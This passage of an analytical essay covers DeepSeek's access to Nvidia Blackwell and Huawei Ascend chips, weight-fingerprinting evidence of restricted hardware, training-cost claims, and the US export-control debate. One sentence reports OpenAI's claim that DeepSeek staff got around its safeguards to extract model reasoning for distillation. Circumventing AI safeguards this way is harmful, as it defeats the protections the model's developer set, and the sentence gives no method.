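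In January 2025, Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek did very little with Huawei's Ascend chips, despite announcing partnerships with the company. In December 2026, DeepSeek said the Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, as TechNode (2026) reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

That statement covers only inference. Training is harder to move off Nvidia chips because thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks and most training software is written for Nvidia hardware. ChinaTalk found that Liang was cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei chips but gave few specifics, and that this was the topic investors asked about most. His main reason for buying Ascends was to support a Chinese hardware industry. This follows from his earlier argument to Yu that Chinese chips struggled because they lacked a community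 of developers at the technical frontier.

### The evidence on restricted chips

Liang reportedly told investors that another reason DeepSeek needed Huawei less than its rivals did was that it could "acquire some noncompliant chips", a phrase ChinaTalk took from the transcript. The phrase most naturally refers to chips that US rules bar from China, but the transcript doesn't make this clear, and Liang didn't say how many chips or where they were.

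The Information had already reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model with thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek did not respond. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that the account "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network. US officials also alleged that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips, but published no technical evidence.

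Will DePue presented evidence that Chinese models were made with export-controlled chips in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published in November 2026. A model starts as random numbers, which training then adjusts, and traces of the original numbers survive in the finished weights. The pattern of the original numbers depends on a starting value called a seed and on the hardware that generated them, including how many processor cores the chip has. Blackwell's B200 and B300 have 148 cores, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, anyone can check them for the pattern.

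DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced the traces. In a search that large, the best match due to luck should reach about 8 sigma (sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation). For the six Chinese models that matched Blackwell, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

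V3 matched the Hopper generation, as expected. V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300. DePue confirmed the V4-Flash result on physical Blackwell chips and ruled out the only known alternative, specially configured AMD hardware, which the US also restricts. He considered that alternative very unlikely for V4-Pro.

This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips. It is weaker evidence that the lab trained V4 on them, because the traces identify only the chip that generated the starting numbers. A lab could start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another, though it would rarely have reason to.

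The weights also don't show where the chips were, so the finding does not prove smuggling. Export controls have mostly governed where chips are sent, and Chinese companies have been able to rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres without breaking the controls. According to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), new US rules in November 2026 are meant to restrict these rentals too.

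Assuming V4 was trained on Blackwell chips, Unemployment Labs estimated that V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500 of them and that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 for two to three months. The uncertainty is wide, and V4-Pro could have needed anywhere from 750 to 6,000. The same method gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The central estimate for V4-Pro is at most a twentieth of the 50,000 chips that Liang said a frontier run would take. DeepSeek seems to have had access to some of the best chips in the world, but far fewer than it wanted.

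### Testing the claim against 150 billion yuan

DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026 total more than 150 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang himself. The company raised the money partly to give employees' shares a market value, but Liang's own figures suggest that money had also become a real limit.

Unemployment Labs put the cost of an installed Blackwell chip at roughly $70,000, based on press reports of a large project in Malaysia. At that price, 50,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion, or about 24 billion yuan. High-Flyer could not have paid for them out of profits, since even its estimated $700 million in fees from 2025, an excellent year, would cover only a fifth of the cost. In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the largest American ones even if it spent everything from its first funding round. The hardware would take only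 about half of that money, but there are always expenses beyond the final training run, as V3 showed.

He was also inconsistent about the cost of data. When an investor asked about labelling, he said DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality work as the American labs. Two questions later he said the bottleneck was time, and that neither more money nor more chips would speed things up. So "money has never been the problem" fairly described DeepSeek in 2024, when training a leading model took 2,048 chips, but it was no longer true by the spring of 2026.

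The funding rounds largely removed that limit, but the shortage of chips remained. Liang's purchase target of 20 billion yuan would pay for more than 40,000 Blackwells at the Malaysian price, nearly the cluster he described. However, DeepSeek cannot legally import them, and Huawei had allocated it the equivalent of 4,000. If the transcript is accurate, Liang's warning that the money would be hard to spend is good evidence of the shortage, because a founder has little to gain from telling investors that their capital may sit idle. Liang also has a reason to blame chips for the lag, since that excuses his own lab, but much richer companies report the same difficulty. Kok and colleagues found that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans after the November rules.

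The best objection is that restricted chips do reach China in large numbers. Nanos, Patel and Sherman wrote in *No Red Flags* (2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth had ended up there. At around two kilowatts per chip, counting servers and cooling, that would be some 750,000 chips, dozens of times the stock that Liang described. If so, the controls mainly limit who can get chips, how many and at what legal risk, rather than keeping them out. More money might help DeepSeek compete for these chips, and it may be able to get more of them than Liang admits. However, a company preparing to list its shares has good reason to avoid that market, and the new rules make it harder to rent chips abroad. If DeepSeek's prospectus discloses spending on hardware, it should show how much of the 150 billion yuan the company has managed to spend on compute.

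## How R1 entered the US argument over export controls

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. By 27 January its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, cutting the company's market value by about $589 billion.

Investors feared that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI with far fewer chips. Nvidia replied the same day that serving DeepSeek's users would take more Nvidia chips, and that the lab's methods relied on computing power that was "fully export control compliant" (The Edge Malaysia, *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*, 2025). The compliance claim mattered in Washington, where people were asking how a Chinese lab had come so close to the best American models after more than two years of controls. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American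 technology companies (Turkel, *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*).

### A price borrowed from V3

Much of the shock over R1 came from a training cost of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek had reported in December 2024 for a different model, V3. The first R1 paper gave no cost, so journalists used V3's. Newsio's *Nvidia calls China’s DeepSeek R1 model an excellent AI advancement* (2025), a copy of a CNBC story, gave R1's "self-reported training cost" as under $6 million and compared it with the billions that Silicon Valley companies were spending.

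That comparison was between the price of one training run and the entire budgets of companies, and DeepSeek's own budget was also much larger than $6 million. In its April 2025 report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on China put High-Flyer's initial funding for the lab at $420 million.

The $6 million was the cost of the foundational training that produced V3. In April 2025 CyberScoop tried to correct earlier accounts of the figure, but wrongly said that it covered only R1's final training run and left out the much larger foundational training. DeepSeek later put the cost of the work specific to R1 at about $294,000.

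A fairer comparison is between V3 and a single American model. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That is perhaps four to nine times as much as V3. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 somewhat weaker than the American models, which he thought accounted for another factor of two in cost. On those assumptions, a Chinese model that cost an eighth as much as year-old American ones was on trend. Both numbers are a competitor's guesses, but they fit the prices, and he accepted DeepSeek's own figure.

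### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Some saw R1 as evidence that the controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) makes this case most fully. It argues that American labs feel less pressure to use chips well because they can buy more whenever they need more computing power. The controls denied Chinese engineers that option, so they had to find cheaper ways to train models. Brookings expects China to have both the chips and the better methods once it makes its own leading chips. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre for responsible AI at New York University, gave a House subcommittee a shorter version of the argument. NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying* quotes her as saying that under pressure, people find ways to do things "differently, cheaper, and better".

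Gregory Allen disputed this in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. He argued that every leading lab wants to get more from its chips because that saves money. High-Flyer's history supports him. In 2021, a year before the first controls, the fund built Fire-Flyer II for half the price of Nvidia's equivalent.

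Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argued in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that if having less compute led to better research, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field. This doesn't quite follow, since a shortage might improve research at a lab with 10,000 chips and still severely limit a lab with ten.

The controls probably influenced which savings DeepSeek looked for. Many of V3's techniques suit chips with slow links between them, the weakness that the first US rule had created. Allen concedes this. But nobody knows what the same engineers would have done with more chips, so critics of the controls can't show that they sped China up. Allen thinks China might already have been ahead without the controls.

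Some of the savings may have come from using models that an American company had already paid to develop, rather than from coping with scarcity. The House committee concluded that DeepSeek had very likely used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning.

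### Chips from before the rules

Lin and Heim thought people were judging the controls too early, because DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, which the first rule had failed to cover.

Allen traces that gap to 2022, when officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip that stayed within the new limits. But Nvidia builds its chips with electrical fuses, which it can blow to switch off faulty parts. It blew some of them on finished A100s to slow the links between chips without reducing computing speed, and so had the legal A800 almost at once. The H800 needed a little more engineering. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not fix the rule until the following October. Nvidia's sales to China that year exceeded $9 billion, although not all of this was for AI chips.

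Lin and Heim argued that if the government had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s, which compute 6.7 times more slowly than the H100. At that ratio, matching V3's 2,048 H800s would have taken about 14,000 H20s. That would have been a serious burden, but not impossible. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had bought or ordered 30,000 H20s by January 2025.

The claim that export controls need time is hard to test because their supporters can repeat it every year. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to check it, and the evidence was mixed. According to the leaked transcript, Liang said the compute available to him was about a twentieth of the American level, which is the kind of gap that Lin and Heim expected. But V4's weights carry traces of Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, so DeepSeek's older stock of chips, which explains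 R1 well, hardly explains V4.

### What efficiency does to the value of a chip

Amodei argued that labs with better methods would buy more chips, not fewer, as investors who sold Nvidia's shares had assumed. In his illustration, a $10 million model solves 40% of a set of coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. If a new method doubles what each dollar buys, a lab could reach 40% for $5 million. But he argued that labs instead spend as much as before, or more, to reach a higher score, because a smarter model is worth so much.

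The events of the next few weeks supported him. Allen reports that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced spending for 2025 nearly 50% above the year before, and that the price of renting H100s on Amazon's cloud rose. Because DeepSeek published its methods, American companies could apply them to far larger stocks of chips. DeepSeek had to suspend new sign-ups. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought it had run out of computing capacity.

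Amodei argued that the controls mattered more after R1 than before, because if each chip now did more, China lost more with each chip it was denied. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, the US and its allies would have such systems to themselves, at least for a while. He wanted to prevent China from gaining military dominance and thought the H20 should be banned too.

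Nvidia agreed that efficiency increases demand but wanted the opposite policy, because running a model for many users takes a lot of chips and Nvidia hoped to sell them. Economics alone can't settle the question, which also depends on how dangerous one thinks it would be for China to have such AI and on whether the controls can keep the chips out. Anthropic and Nvidia both have money at stake, since a chip shortage at a rival lab would help Anthropic and Nvidia would profit from supplying that lab.

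Amodei's optimism about enforcement now looks shaky. He argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars of trade but not a hundred billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to move. Nanos and colleagues' estimate implies that some 750,000 restricted chips have reached China. Theft is another way around the controls. A LessWrong post, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, predicted that China could steal the first very powerful models almost immediately. A commenter replied that even then China would probably lack the computing power to compete.

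### Huawei's protected market

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, objects to the controls because he argues that they help Huawei. If American companies cannot sell in China, he says, Huawei has the market to itself and can use the income to improve its chips and spread its standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he told two House committees in prepared remarks on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He had valued China's AI market at $50 billion the year before.

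Allen's evidence suggests that Huawei's chip sales are limited more by factory capacity than by demand. Export controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Chinese manufacturers have to use older processes. Huawei was still rationing chips among its buyers in 2026, and more demand would not have helped it make many more. Nvidia was also short of supply in the years after 2022, so each chip it sold to China meant one fewer for another customer, usually an American one.

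China also wants to make its own chips, and lifting the US controls would not end that effort. At the February 2025 symposium that Liang attended, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028.

Huang's argument is stronger for software. Liang had blamed the weakness of Chinese chips on a lack of leading developers, and DeepSeek now serves users on Huawei's Ascend chips and publishes code that helps others do the same. The controls gave one of China's best engineering teams a reason to do that work, which will still be useful when Huawei can make more chips.

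### Liang as a witness

Supporters of the controls often quoted Liang. Lin and Heim cited his complaint about the embargo on high-end chips as proof that the rules hurt. Allen quoted his 2024 remark to Yu about chip bans to show that Liang was "under no illusions" that the controls helped him.

Allen also cited Liang as saying that US restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power, and attributed this to training on H800s. But when Liang explained the figure to Yu, he blamed Chinese labs' methods, which would put them behind even with the best chips.

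The Brookings piece does not quote Liang, but its argument that scarcity forced DeepSeek to innovate holds only if he was right that chips were scarce. Amodei, who didn't quote him either, wrote that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American labs, which is hard to reconcile with Liang's complaint. *DeepSeek Unmasked* also omits Liang's remark about chips and presents him mainly as an owner with links to the state. The committee's press release misspelled his name as "Lian Wenfang".

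Liang's remark is good evidence that the controls hindered DeepSeek, because it was specific and he made it six months before R1 turned the lab into a political issue. As a founder in Hangzhou, he was in no position to judge whether the controls were worthwhile. That depends on what the US gained from the delay and what it lost through Nvidia's sales and Huawei's progress.

### The H20 and the House report

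The Biden administration published its last major chip rule, the AI diffusion framework, a week before R1 came out. It limited chip sales around the world, partly to stop smuggling and to keep Chinese companies from using overseas data centres. R1 played no part in the rule, which the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025.

After DeepSeek released R1, both Amodei and the RAND authors called for restrictions on the H20, because reasoning models use so much inference. In April the administration began requiring a license to export the chip, which could cost Nvidia $5.5 billion. But according to Nvidia's securities filing, the government told the company that the reason was the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer.

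The House committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked* a day after news of the H20 restriction. The committee cited DeepSeek as its reason for recommending controls on the H20, limits on remote access to American chips, and technology to verify where exported chips are. It also opened an investigation into Nvidia's sales in Asia for the same stated reason, according to FDD's *Probing DeepSeek’s Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025).

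The report's evidence on chips was weaker than its language suggested. It took its total of 60,000 chips from SemiAnalysis and said that the US currently restricted tens of thousands of them. The word "currently" is important because 50,000 were A100s, H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had been free to sell to China at one time or another. Only the 10,000 H100s had never been legal to sell there. The press release *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), from the House Select Committee on China, presented this as a finding headed "Illicit Chip Procurement".

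### Selling again, with conditions

The administration reversed its H20 decision in July 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the change with a version of Huang's argument that the US should keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. His argument did not include DeepSeek, although the H20 was the chip that DeepSeek's critics had most wanted to block.

China then became an obstacle to sales. That summer its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. DeepSeek was not a stated reason for this either.

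In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. In his announcement he spoke of national security and American jobs and did not mention DeepSeek.

DeepSeek came up again in the export control debate on 28 January 2026, when John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick about the new H200 rule. The rule requires exporters to certify that the chips will not be used for military purposes. Moolenaar argued that DeepSeek showed why such promises were worthless. Nvidia had treated the company as an ordinary civilian customer, and researchers later found procurement records showing that the Chinese military was adopting its models. Moolenaar wanted strict enforcement even if that ended H200 sales to China.

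The letter also drew on internal Nvidia documents, which showed that the company's engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800s. This help from the chips' designer weakens the idea that scarcity alone made the lab inventive. It is less clear that Nvidia acted improperly. The letter says that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist at the time, and the figure it presents as an internal boast, 2.788 million H800 hours to train V3, is in DeepSeek's published report.

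Few H200s have reached China. They made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to EconoTimes, and Chinese restrictions prevented Nvidia from selling all the chips the US had licensed. This is a problem for Huang's case, because a US licence does little to win customers from Huawei if Beijing won't let them buy Nvidia's chips.

### From DeepSeek to Megaspeed

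Members of the House committee have continued to seek tighter limits on chipmaking equipment and better tracking of exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to build location verification into their chips, much as the committee recommended in its DeepSeek report a month earlier.

In November 2026 the administration acted on another of the report's ideas, remote-access controls, which the committee had proposed 19 months earlier because of DeepSeek. The new rule makes data centres and chip exporters check who owns and controls their customers, so that Chinese companies cannot train advanced models on American chips abroad. It also requires licenses to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) explains. The Bureau of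 Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), doesn't mention DeepSeek and gives the rule's purpose as preventing buyers from evading existing rules through data centres in third countries.

By then lawmakers had a new example in Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had reportedly acquired billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US investigators were examining whether it had smuggled some of them to China. On 17 November, 15 national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence of smuggling, or had "deliberately blinded itself". NBC News's account, republished as *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), covers Megaspeed and several criminal cases but does not mention DeepSeek.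 A source told NBC that Nvidia itself was not the target of any existing national security investigation.

Huang, who had stepped down in November and since returned as CEO, answered questions from the two House committees for about 12 hours on 1 December. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of chip diversion, but he told the committees that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). That summary comes from the committee's Republican majority, which was plainly trying to embarrass him. It mentions Megaspeed repeatedly but does not mention DeepSeek.
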